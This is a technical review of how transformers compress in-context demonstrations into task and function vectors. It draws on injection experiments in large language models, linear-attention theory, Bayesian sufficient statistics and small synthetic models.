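# Theoretical models of how transformers compress demonstrations into task vectors

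## What is a task vector, and why look for one in a small transformer?

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. A task vector is a list of numbers taken from inside a transformer while it processes a few worked examples of a task. When researchers insert the vector into the same network later, the network performs the task on a new input without seeing any examples. Two research groups reported such vectors in 2023 in language models with billions of parameters, but did not explain how training produces them. Some theoretical work has since studied much smaller transformers, which researchers train from scratch on artificial tasks. The mathematics of these models is sometimes tractable, and the researchers know exactly what the training data contained.

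### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is the hidden state at that position. Each layer works by addition. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update as

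$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th attention head. Attention heads move information between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

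A head decides what to move by taking dot products. Let the rows of a matrix $H$ be the hidden states, and let three trained matrices turn them into $Q = HW_Q$, $K = HW_K$ and $V = HW_V$, known as queries, keys and values. (These "queries" exist at every position and have nothing to do with the query of a prompt, defined below.) The standard formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017); with the causal mask written in, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it reads

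$$\mathrm{Attn}(H) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so every position receives a weighted average of the values. The mask $M$ is zero where a position may read and minus infinity where the other token comes later in the sequence. A token can therefore draw on itself and on what precedes it, and on nothing after it.

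### One prompt, two ways to answer it

Given the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a capable language model continues with "light", even though its weights have not changed and no instruction mentions opposites. Performing a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. Each example pair is a demonstration, and the new input, "dark", is the query.

The network could predict the answer directly, by comparing "dark" with each demonstration and combining the results. Or the early layers could first condense the demonstrations into something like "give the opposite", and the later layers could apply that to "dark". If the second description is right, a single hidden state at some middle layer holds the task, and we should be able to extract it and use it elsewhere.

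Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested exactly this. Write $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the transformer. Their hypothesis was that

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations into a vector $\theta$ without regard to the query, and $f$ applies $\theta$ to the query without looking at the demonstrations again. Neither half is obvious. The final arrow comes after the query, so its hidden state may contain traces of the query, and the later layers remain free to read the demonstrations directly. Injection, which means placing a vector from one run into the hidden state of another, deals with both problems:

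1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, say "hot → cold, up → down, big →".
2. Copy the hidden state at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is $\theta$, and it cannot depend on "dark", which the model has not yet received.
3. Start a second run on "dark →" alone.
4. When that run reaches layer $L$, overwrite the hidden state at its arrow with $\theta$.
5. Let the remaining layers finish, and read off the prediction.

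Blocking attention to the query in step 1, instead of using a dummy query, worked poorly. The best $L$ has to be found by trial and error on held-out data, and it was an intermediate layer in every model.

The experiment covered 18 tasks with one-token answers, including alphabet exercises, translation, verb forms and capital cities, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the injected vector, the models kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy they reached with demonstrations in the prompt. With neither demonstrations nor vector, accuracy was 10 to 20%. Results varied by task and model. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy on converting letters to lower case was 1.00 with the ordinary prompt but 0.46 with injection. In the smallest model, injection lowered accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation from 0.76 to 0.26. On "output the first letter of the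 list", the 30-billion-parameter model scored 0.96 with neither demonstrations nor vector, so a high score with injection on that task is not evidence that the vector works.

Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the two sources of information conflict, by leaving the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and injecting the vector of another. In the three pairs of tasks they tried, the model performed the injected task with accuracies of 0.77, 0.78 and 0.95. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the later layers get most of their information about the task from the demonstrations.

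Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues coined "task vector" for a direction in the space of a model's *weights*. Hendel and colleagues knowingly reused the term for hidden states, which is the only sense used here.

### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues began from nearly the same observation. They averaged the last-token hidden state of GPT-J over many antonym prompts and added the average, at layer 12, to a run with only a query in the prompt. The model then produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. They suspected that the whole hidden state was too imprecise a representation of the task, so they looked for the parts of the network that carry it.

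Their method was to break the prompt and see which head could repair it. First they computed each head's mean output $\bar a^t_{\ell j}$ at the last token over intact prompts for task $t$. Next they shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, giving a prompt $\tilde p$ from which the model could no longer infer the rule. While the model processed $\tilde p$, they replaced one head's output with its intact mean and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer $y_q$ rose:

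$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^t_{\ell j})[y_q] - f(\tilde p)[y_q]$$

Averaging this over prompts and tasks gives every head a score. In GPT-J they kept the best 10 of 448 heads, most of them in the early-middle layers, and found that those heads put most of their attention on the *answers* in the demonstrations. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of these heads' mean outputs:

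$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^t_{\ell j}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is now the set of chosen heads. To inject it, they added $v_t$ to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way up the network.

| Accuracy over six tasks | Query only | Query only, with function vector | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
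| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures count only test queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector recovers. On 34 further tasks, the query-only figure was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2. In GPT-J, the vector helped little on a handful of tasks, including synonyms and sentiment. It also worked in prompts that don't resemble a list of examples. After 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised GPT-J's rate of correct antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%.

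Adding such a vector in the late layers had almost no effect. If it merely raised the probability of certain output words, it should work there as well as anywhere, so the middle layers must process it further. The vector also can't be a fixed offset between word embeddings. A single antonym vector $v$ works in both directions, so an offset would have to satisfy both big + $v$ = small and small + $v$ = big, which forces $v = 0$. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation the network already has available.

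### Two objects under similar names

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) credits both groups with discovering function vectors concurrently. That is loosely right, but the two kinds of vector are built and used differently. The vector of Hendel and colleagues is a complete hidden state from one run, so it includes whatever that position held besides the task, such as some trace of the dummy query. A function vector is a sum of averages over 100 prompts, taken from heads in several layers, and it need not match any hidden state that occurred in a run. Hendel and colleagues' vector replaces the receiving hidden state, whereas a function vector is added to it.

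Todd and colleagues added an averaged hidden state to GPT-J on query-only prompts, and the model reached only 9.5% accuracy across their six tasks. Hendel and colleagues report 68% on antonyms and 72% on capitals in the same model, but they overwrote the hidden state with one from a single run, at a tuned layer and in a different prompt format. The results don't conflict, because the methods differ. Overwriting also removes whatever the receiving position had computed by itself, which may account for part of the gap.

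### What pretrained models cannot settle

Hendel and colleagues say they do not explain how the task vector forms or how the network uses it. More experiments on the same models would only partly answer these questions.

The first is the training data. GPT-J was trained on 402 billion tokens of text. Nobody chose how often lists of opposites appeared in it, or in what format, and removing them to see whether the antonym vector disappears would mean retraining the model. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues had raised a version of this problem a year earlier in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). They noted that it is unclear whether a large language model learns a new task from the prompt or just uses the prompt to identify one of the many tasks in its training data.

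The other reason is that a task like "give the opposite" has no known coordinates to check a vector against. Todd and colleagues tried to read function vectors by converting them into words. The past-tense vector gave past-tense verbs, but the English-to-French vector gave fragments of nonsense even though it worked. When they replaced the antonym vector with one that matched its top 100 words, accuracy dropped from 48.2% to 4.8%, so a list of associated words doesn't capture what these vectors hold.

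Training a small model on a synthetic task avoids both obstacles. The experimenter draws the task, so its true parameters are known, and can retrain the model with one thing changed. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, used this approach because the pretraining of large models is opaque. They also turned the injection test into a definition. In their version, called task vector prompting, they extract a vector $\tau$ from demonstrations alone and inject it into a run that has only a query. They count a task vector as formed if the resulting accuracy is close to that of ordinary in-context learning and higher than with the query alone. Whether a small model passes depends on its depth and prompt format, among other things. Applying the findings to large models requires separate evidence.

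### The standard synthetic set-up

Most of these experiments descend from the design of Garg and colleagues. For each training prompt they drew a fresh function. In the linear case this means a weight vector $w$ of 20 random Gaussian numbers, with $f(x) = w \cdot x$. They then drew random inputs and laid out inputs and outputs in alternation:

$$P = (x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots, x_{k+1}, f(x_{k+1}))$$

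The model has to predict $f(x_{i+1})$ at the position of every $x_{i+1}$, from the prefix $P^i$ that contains the $i$ earlier pairs and the new input. Training adjusts the weights, now called $\theta$, to make the squared error as small as possible on average over prompts and over the positions within each prompt:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{k+1}\, \mathbb{E}_P \sum_{i=0}^{k} \big(f(x_{i+1}) - M_\theta(P^i)\big)^2$$

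where $M_\theta$ is the transformer with those weights. The causal mask makes this cheap, since one pass yields every prediction and none of them can use a later answer. It also means that the model must be ready to answer after one demonstration, after two, and so on, which is a reason to expect some running summary of the task along the sequence. It does not guarantee one.

The model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and it trained on about 32 million random functions. On functions not in its training data, its normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40. Always answering zero gives an error of 1, and exact least squares reaches 0 at 20 demonstrations. Memorising the training functions cannot explain the model's accuracy, because picking the best of all 32 million training weight vectors would leave an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only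 10,000 distinct weight vectors did about as well, although the best of those would leave an error of about 0.5.

Garg and colleagues studied the model's predictions but did not look for a vector inside it. Prediction error alone cannot show whether there is one.

### Linear attention

The softmax makes exact analysis hard, because it puts exponentials in every weight and divides by their sum. Theorists often leave it out. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, had already replaced it with plain dot products of transformed vectors, for speed: the order of multiplication then no longer matters, and the cost grows with the length of the sequence instead of its square. The theory papers use a still simpler version. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, write a layer as

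$$Z_\ell = Z_{\ell-1} + \frac{1}{n}\, V Z_{\ell-1} M \left(Z_{\ell-1}^\top Q\, Z_{\ell-1}\right)$$

The tokens are now the columns of $Z$, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. $Q$ now denotes a single trained matrix that replaces both $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and $V$ combines the value matrix with the head's output projection. The mask $M$ only stops tokens from attending to the final token, so earlier tokens can attend to later demonstrations, which a causal language model does not allow.

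A small case shows what the simplification buys. Put each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ into a single token, with one number as the answer, and put the query $x_q$ into the last token with a zero where its answer should go. Choose $Q$ so that it compares inputs and $V$ so that it passes on answers. One layer then outputs

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

Suppose we fit a weight vector to the same demonstrations by gradient descent on half the mean squared error, starting from zero. The first step, with step size 1, gives $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, which predicts the same $\hat y$ for $x_q$. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) established this correspondence between a linear attention layer and a gradient step. Garg and colleagues had used this averaging rule as a baseline, and their trained transformer beat it by a wide margin.

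The formula for $\hat y$ also shows why good predictions do not prove that a task vector exists. As written above, it predicts directly by comparing the query with each $x_i$ and adding up the answers, weighted by those comparisons. The same formula can be regrouped as $\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i\right)\cdot x_q$, which summarizes the demonstrations first and then applies the summary to the query. Both forms give the same prediction for every prompt. But in this one-layer network the query enters each term before the sum, so no hidden state contains the summary and there would be no task vector to extract.

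## What would a vector have to hold to stand in for the examples?

A vector can replace the demonstrations only if a model could answer every query as well from the vector as from the demonstrations. How many numbers the vector must hold depends on the family of tasks, not on the network, so we can work it out without looking inside a transformer. Statisticians call a summary of data *sufficient* if nothing else in the data would improve the conclusions. Here, a vector is sufficient if the best prediction for every query can be computed from the query and the vector alone.

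### Linear regression

Let each task be a weight vector $w$ with $d$ entries, and let each answer be $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ plus some random noise. Write $D$ for the demonstrations. The posterior is the probability of each possible $w$ given $D$, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average answer under the posterior. Since the answer is linear in $w$, we can move the average inside:

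$$\hat y = \mathbb{E}[w \cdot x \mid D] = \mathbb{E}[w \mid D] \cdot x$$

The query enters only at the last step, so a model that has the $d$ numbers in $\mathbb{E}[w \mid D]$ can discard the demonstrations and still answer any query as well as possible, however long the prompt was.

To compute those numbers we need to know how the tasks arise. Suppose the entries of $w$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior density of $w$ is then proportional to

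$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 - \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\|w\|^2\right)$$

This is another Gaussian, so its mean sits at its peak. Setting the gradient of the exponent to zero gives $d$ linear equations for the mean $\hat w$:

$$\left(X^\top X + \lambda I\right)\hat w = X^\top y, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ lists the answers. This is the formula of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. As the noise shrinks to zero it turns into ordinary least squares. With fewer than $d$ demonstrations, many weight vectors fit noiseless data exactly, and the formula then picks the shortest.

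Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared trained transformers with this formula. Their main model had 16 layers and took 8-dimensional inputs. On noiseless data, its predictions differed from those of least squares by a normalised squared error below 0.01 at almost every prompt length, including prompts with fewer than eight demonstrations, where the model predicted as if using the shortest weight vector that fit them. When they added noise and varied $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$, the ridge penalty that best matched the model was always the optimal one, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. The outputs are therefore close to what a model would produce if it held $\hat w$ and applied it, but this doesn't establish that the model holds $\hat w$.

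### A summary that can take in more examples

The mean of $w$ is enough to answer queries but not enough to keep learning. When $d = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = \tau^2$, the mean is $\hat w = \sum x_i y_i / (\sum x_i^2 + 1)$. A prompt with the single demonstration $x = 1$, $y = 2$ gives $\hat w = 1$, as does a prompt with $x = 2$, $y = 2.5$. Adding the demonstration $x = 1$, $y = 3$ to both moves the first estimate to 5/3 but the second only to 4/3, because the larger input had already left less uncertainty about the weight. A model that had kept only the mean would not have enough information to make the correct update.

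When we multiply out the squares in the posterior, the demonstrations appear only in $w^\top X^\top X w$, $w^\top X^\top y$ and $y^\top y$. The last term does not involve $w$, so it cancels when we normalise. It is therefore sufficient for the vector to hold $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$, whether or not the prior over $w$ is Gaussian. A new demonstration adds $x x^\top$ to the first and $x y$ to the second. Because $X^\top X$ is symmetric, the two together contain $d(d+1)/2 + d$ numbers.

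Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on prompts with 63 demonstrations of a six-dimensional regression task. The raw demonstrations contain $63 \times 7 = 441$ numbers, the updatable summary 27, and the estimate of $w$ just 6. Their hidden states had 64 entries, so either summary would fit at one number per entry, and the raw demonstrations would not. (They drew $w$ from a mixture of Gaussians, so the ridge formula is not exactly right for their data, but this does not change the counts.)

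Attention gives every position in a transformer access to all earlier demonstrations, so the model could compute a new estimate of $w$ at each position instead of carrying a summary and updating it.

### Other families of tasks

Suppose the training data contains only $K$ different tasks, and the model has learned all of them in its weights. The demonstrations then only have to show which task they come from. The posterior over tasks consists of $K$ probabilities that sum to 1, so it has $K - 1$ free numbers, and the best prediction is the average of the $K$ tasks' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. The posterior can also be updated with a new example by multiplying each probability by how likely that task makes the new answer, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

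One of Yang and colleagues' task families works this way. Each task maps a whole number $x$ to $ax + b$, wrapped around at 1,000, with $a$ equal to 1, 2 or 3 and $b$ equal to 0, 1 or 2. That makes nine tasks, whose probabilities can be described by eight free numbers. After the demonstration 1 → 3, three tasks remain possible: $(a,b) = (1,2)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,0)$. For the query 5, the best prediction gives 7, 11 and 15 a probability of one third each. A second demonstration, 5 → 11, leaves only $(2,1)$.

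The number of parameters in a task can be a poor guide to the size of the summary. Yang and colleagues also used $y = \sin(w \cdot x)$, which has the same $d$ parameters as linear regression. But because sine is nonlinear, the mean of $w$ is not a sufficient summary for this task. In one dimension, suppose the demonstrations leave $w = 0$ and $w = \pi$ equally likely, and the query is $x = 1/2$. The two possible answers are 0 and 1, so the best prediction is 0.5. If the demonstrations instead show that $w$ is exactly $\pi/2$, the best prediction is $\sin(\pi/4) \approx 0.71$, even though the mean of $w$ is $\pi/2$ in both cases.

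For a Gaussian posterior with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $S$, the right answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sin(w\cdot x) \mid D] = \sin(m \cdot x)\, e^{-x^\top S x/2}$$

so the model would need the covariance as well, which brings the count back to 27 for $d = 6$. The true posterior is messier still, because many values of $w \cdot x$ share the same sine. Only once the demonstrations have fixed $w$ do $d$ numbers suffice again.

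For some families of functions, no fixed-length vector is enough. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, give the example of functions drawn from a Gaussian process, a standard way to generate random smooth curves. With a common choice of smoothness, such a function has infinitely many parameters. They expected a model that compares the query with every demonstration to do better on these functions than one that must first compress the demonstrations.

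### Getting the answer without the summary

A network need not store a short summary of the demonstrations, even where one exists. The earlier formula for one layer of linear attention is an example. Suppose $w = (2, -1)$, the demonstrations are $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(0,1) \to -1$, and the query is $(3,1)$. The right answer is $2 \cdot 3 - 1 \cdot 1 = 5$. Without the factor $1/n$, the layer multiplies each demonstration's answer by the dot product of its input with the query, which is 3 for the first and 1 for the second. It then adds the results to get $3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot (-1) = 5$, without first computing $w$.

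The other route first adds up the demonstrations, $2 \cdot (1,0) - 1 \cdot (0,1) = (2,-1)$, and then takes the dot product with the query, which again gives 5. This route produces the vector $(2,-1)$ before the query arrives, whereas the attention layer never forms it. After the layer runs, the query's token contains $(3,1)$ and the number 5. Copying that 5 into a run with the query $(0,2)$ would not help, because the right answer there is $-2$.

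The sum equalled $w$ only because the two inputs were perpendicular and had length 1. In general, for noiseless data, $\sum_i x_i y_i = X^\top X w$. Change the second demonstration to $(0,2) \to -2$, which fits the same $w$, and both routes give 2 instead of 5. Training can correct part of this. Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, writes the prediction of a trained layer as approximately

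$$\hat y \approx x_q^\top\, \Gamma\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$$

where the matrix $\Gamma$ comes from the layer's weights. Ideally $\Gamma$ is the inverse of the covariance of the inputs. It is the same for every prompt, so it can undo a stretch that all prompts share but not the accidents of one particular set of demonstrations. More layers can deal with those.

### Gradient descent with no weights to update

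Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, showed how to stack such layers so that each performs one step of gradient descent. A step of gradient descent would change the weights by $\Delta w$ and so change the prediction for $x_i$ by $\Delta w \cdot x_i$. Each layer subtracts that amount from the answer in the demonstration's token, without forming an updated weight vector. The next layer then treats the remaining error as the new answer. Meanwhile, the prediction builds up in the query's token.

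With the demonstrations $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(0,2) \to -2$, the query $(3,1)$ and a step size of 1/4 (again without $1/n$), the tokens develop like this:

| Layers applied | Answer left in the token of (1, 0) | Answer left in the token of (0, 2) | Prediction for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.125 | 0 | 1.625 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0 | 2.47 |
| In the limit | 0 | 0 | 5 |

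Gradient descent would have reached the weight vector $(0.875, -1)$ after two steps. This vector gives the same prediction, 1.625, but no token contains it. So a network can run an iterative learning algorithm over many layers and still have no task vector to extract.

Akyürek and colleagues proved that the opposite design is possible too. Their construction copies $x_1$ to the position of $y_1$, computes the error $w \cdot x_1 - y_1$ for a starting guess $w$, and writes the corrected vector $w'$ into the hidden state. Later operations move $w'$ along and multiply it by the next input. Each demonstration costs a fixed number of layers, and the hidden state needs a size proportional to $d$. A second construction follows the ridge solution. It stores an inverse matrix $A^{-1}$ and revises it for each new input:

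$$(A + xx^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1}x}$$

Storing a matrix takes space proportional to $d^2$, but trained models came close to ridge regression with less. For $d = 8$, a hidden size of 16 was enough, while the updatable summary has 44 numbers. Because the data had no noise, the summary could be smaller, but it would still need more than 16 numbers. These small models therefore probably did not pass a complete updatable summary from one position to the next.

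### Comparing trained weights with the construction

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them, so von Oswald and colleagues compared trained weights with the constructed ones. They trained a single layer of linear attention on noiseless regression problems, mostly with ten demonstrations in ten dimensions, and put each input in the same token as its answer. After they corrected for an arbitrary scale factor, the two sets of matrices matched closely enough to see by eye, and averaging them left the loss unchanged. The trained layer and one step of gradient descent also deteriorated together when the test inputs were larger than those in training, which two different algorithms would be unlikely to do. These results are strong evidence for direct prediction in one layer of linear attention.

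The match weakens with depth. A model that applied the same layer twice did better than two steps of plain gradient descent. It behaved like a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also multiplies the inputs by $I - \gamma X^\top X$ at each step. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that later steps make more even progress. With five separate layers, the researchers had to fit a step size and a $\gamma$ for every layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but rescaling no longer made the weights match, so the evidence for models this deep concerns only their outputs. With softmax attention, the agreement was worse and required some changes to the architecture.

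Language models also receive inputs and answers as separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on that format, it matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. The first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the neighbouring token shortly before the loss dropped, which suggests that this layer joined inputs to their answers. Dong and colleagues found a similar split when they analysed linear attention with restricted weights, with one layer joining the pairs and the remaining layers running GD++.

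### Reading w from a hidden state

None of these studies matched the weights of a deep softmax transformer to a construction, but Akyürek and colleagues looked for $w$ in the hidden states. They used probes, small networks trained to predict a quantity from another network's hidden states while that network's weights stay fixed. On a four-dimensional problem, a probe could recover $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares $w$ from around layer 12, the order in which a textbook algorithm would compute them. Neither could be recovered at the input layer. Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, so the model does not store the plain list of numbers used in the constructions. As a control, the researchers trained a second transformer on tasks that all had the same $w$, so it had nothing to infer from the prompt. Probes on that model did significantly worse.

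The probe's design complicates the result because it averages the hidden states over positions, with learned weights, before making its prediction. If each demonstration's hidden state held only its own product $x_i y_i$, this averaging would produce $X^\top y$ (up to scale) even if the network had never summed these products. The learned weights are evidence against this for short prompts, since up to the fourth demonstration the probe read mainly from the latest answer. With longer prompts, it weighted all the answers after the fourth evenly. We would also expect this if each of them held a finished copy of $w$, because four noiseless demonstrations determine $w$ completely.

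Another of their measurements is some evidence against a stored $\hat w$. A model that stored $\hat w$ and took its dot product with the query would give predictions exactly linear in the query. In eight dimensions, with few demonstrations, the predictions were not quite linear, and they became linear only gradually as the prompt grew. The model may apply a stored vector imprecisely, or it may be doing something else.

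Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses what the probe finds. The demonstrations determine $w$, so a network that processes them thoroughly will probably contain information about $w$ somewhere, and a capable probe can finish the calculation itself. To test whether the model uses this information, we have to change the hidden state and see how the output changes. Suppose the hidden state encodes $(2,-1)$ and the query is $(3,1)$. If we edit the hidden state to encode $(1,1)$, a model that relies on that encoding should change its answer from 5 to 4. If the answer stays at 5, it comes from elsewhere. Akyürek and colleagues, who call their probing results preliminary, did not make this edit. Injecting a task vector is the same kind of edit, so it provides stronger evidence than a probe.

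Mittal and colleagues show that a model can fail to make proper use of information that a probe can read from its vector. In their model, one transformer compresses the demonstrations into a short vector, and a second network makes predictions from only that vector and the query. On linear regression, a linear probe could accurately read the weights $w$ from the vector. But the model predicted poorly on queries drawn with three times the spread used in training, where computing $w \cdot x$ would have worked well. Most of the error disappeared when they trained the model with a fixed dot product in place of the second network, so the learned network had evidently not been using the vector as a set of regression weights.

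They then searched for edits that would switch the model's answers from one task to another, and found them in the compressed vector but not in an ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer could still have stored a summary spread over many layers and positions. It also had no causal mask and made only one prediction per prompt, so training did little to encourage a running summary. Yang and colleagues found usable vectors in small causal transformers, but suspect that deeper ones rely on them less.

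## When does a small transformer form a task vector on its own?

Yang and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, a causal transformer, from scratch and looked for task vectors in it. The model had 3 layers, 4 attention heads per layer, and hidden states of 64 numbers. It had no positional embeddings (vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence), so the causal mask was its only source of information about token order. Training took 300,000 steps, each with 256 new prompts of up to 63 demonstrations. The loss was the ordinary prediction error on the answers, with no term rewarding the formation of a task vector.

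The tasks were the three families described above: linear regression with six weights, its sinusoidal variant and the nine modular token mappings. In both kinds of regression, the weight vectors fell into six clusters. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) had proposed clustering them because real-world data seems to fall into groups of similar tasks. Each cluster centres on a weight vector with a single 1 and five 0s. A typical task is therefore to return roughly one coordinate of the input, such as the third, with small random changes to all six weights.

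### Injecting the vector before the query

In these prompts, every input after the first comes directly after an answer, and the vector that Yang and colleagues found sits at the answer tokens. A query on its own has no answer before it, so there would be nowhere to put the vector. They solved this by starting every prompt with an extra token $z$, whose embedding the model learns during training:

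$$P = (z, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1})$$

For task vector prompting, they replaced the hidden state of $z$ in a run on just $(z, x)$ with the hidden state at $y_k$ from the same layer. They tried every layer and kept the one with the lowest total loss over $N = 50$ prompts for the same task.

In linear regression, the squared error was about 0.25 with the vector, compared with about 1.2 for predictions made without any information about the task. The model did slightly better with the demonstrations in the prompt. Yang and colleagues conclude that task vectors emerge naturally in small models, but they call the encoding weak and possibly spread over several places.

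We can work out roughly how much information an error of 0.25 corresponds to. Since the inputs are standard Gaussians, predicting with weights $u$ when the true weights are $w$ costs $\|w-u\|^2$ on average. Without any information, the best $u$ is the average of all training weights, which is 1/6 in each coordinate. If the weights scatter around their cluster's centre with standard deviation $s$, the expected cost is

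$$1 + 6s^2 - \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Yang and colleagues give the variance $s^2$ as 1/4, which would make this 2.3, but the 1.2 they report fits a standard deviation of 1/4. In that case, a prediction based only on the right cluster would have an error of $6s^2 = 0.375$. The vector's error is lower, so it apparently also contains some information about the individual weights.

Yang and colleagues found that in one head of the second layer, each input token attended mainly to the answer just before it, and each answer token attended to itself and the previous answer. They take this to mean that the answer tokens store the task and that the model updates it with each demonstration. But attention in each layer reads what the layer below produced at earlier positions, so information that moves only from one answer to the next advances by one demonstration per layer. To use 63 demonstrations, a three-layer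 model must also have heads that read many positions at once.

They then plotted the hidden states at the answer tokens along the directions of greatest variation. The hidden states for three tasks began to form separate groups after the second layer, though the groups overlapped considerably. But the three tasks were the exact centres of three clusters in the training data, so we can't tell from the plot whether the hidden states also distinguish tasks within a cluster.

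### What averaging removes

Yang and colleagues seem to have averaged the vectors from the 50 prompts, as well as using the prompts to choose a layer. They give a formula only for choosing the layer, but they describe the vectors from larger $N$ as "more concentrated and purified", which suggests averaging over the $N$ prompts. The error was at chance when $N$ was 1 and fell steadily as they raised $N$ to 2, 5, 10 and 50. An unlucky choice among three layers could hardly explain this steady fall.

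To see what an average does, write the hidden state from prompt $j$ as

$$h_j = m(w) + e_j$$

where $m(w)$ is the average hidden state over all possible prompts for the task $w$, and $e_j$ is whatever is peculiar to prompt $j$. The last input and its answer contribute to $e_j$, as does any error in the model's estimate of $w$ that comes from the particular demonstrations it received. In an average over $N$ independent prompts, $m(w)$ stays as it was while the mean squared size of the remainder falls to $1/N$ of its original value.

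Yang and colleagues attribute the failure at $N = 1$ to regression weights being continuous, which means two tasks can be very close together and hard to separate from one prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model predicts well from one prompt when it has the demonstrations, so the network as a whole has enough information to tell the tasks apart. The single hidden state either lacks some of that information or mixes it with other information that spoils the prediction after injection.

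Attention in the last layer could account for the difference. In an ordinary run, the query's position can attend to all the answer tokens in that layer, but after injection it can attend to only one vector. If each answer token held a rough version of the task, attention could average out the errors across positions, much as the researchers did across prompts. Nobody has tested this, but a simple check would be to inject the average over several answer tokens from the same prompt.

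A rough calculation suggests that noise from individual prompts is only part of the problem. If this noise adds to the error in proportion to $1/N$ and accounts for the rise to 1.2 at $N = 1$, it would add only about 0.02 at $N = 50$. Most of the 0.25 would then have to come from something that averaging doesn't remove, such as information that the model keeps elsewhere.

This vector therefore combines information from 50 prompts, not just one. A single prompt with four demonstrations does not determine the six weights in $w$, but the 50 prompts contain 200 demonstrations in total. Even with this extra information, the averaged vector performed slightly worse than ordinary in-context learning. Averaging also requires knowing which prompts share a task, and the model does not have this information when it processes them one at a time. In this respect the vector is closer to a function vector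 than to the single-run vectors of Hendel and colleagues.

### An arrow between input and answer

Language-model experiments usually put an arrow or similar token between each input and its answer. Yang and colleagues trained their three-layer model on prompts in this format and could not find a task vector.

| Training prompt | Tokens from which they took a vector | Run that received it | Error with the vector |
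|---|---|---|---|
| $z,\ x_1, y_1,\ x_2, y_2, \dots$ | answers and $z$ | $z,\ x$ | well below chance |
| $x_1 \to y_1,\ x_2 \to y_2, \dots$ | arrows | $x \to$ | near chance |
| $z,\ x_1 \to y_1,\ x_2 \to y_2, \dots$ | answers and $z$ | $z,\ x \to$ | near chance |

The method of extraction made little difference. Besides replacing the hidden state, they tried adding the difference between it and the hidden state from a run on the query alone, and adding only the main direction of that difference. They also learned a weighted mixture of the two hidden states for every layer. All four methods beat chance when inputs and answers alternated directly, and none did when an arrow separated them. This makes it less likely that they missed a vector because of the method they chose. However, every method intervened at a single token position, so none could have detected a summary spread over several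 positions.

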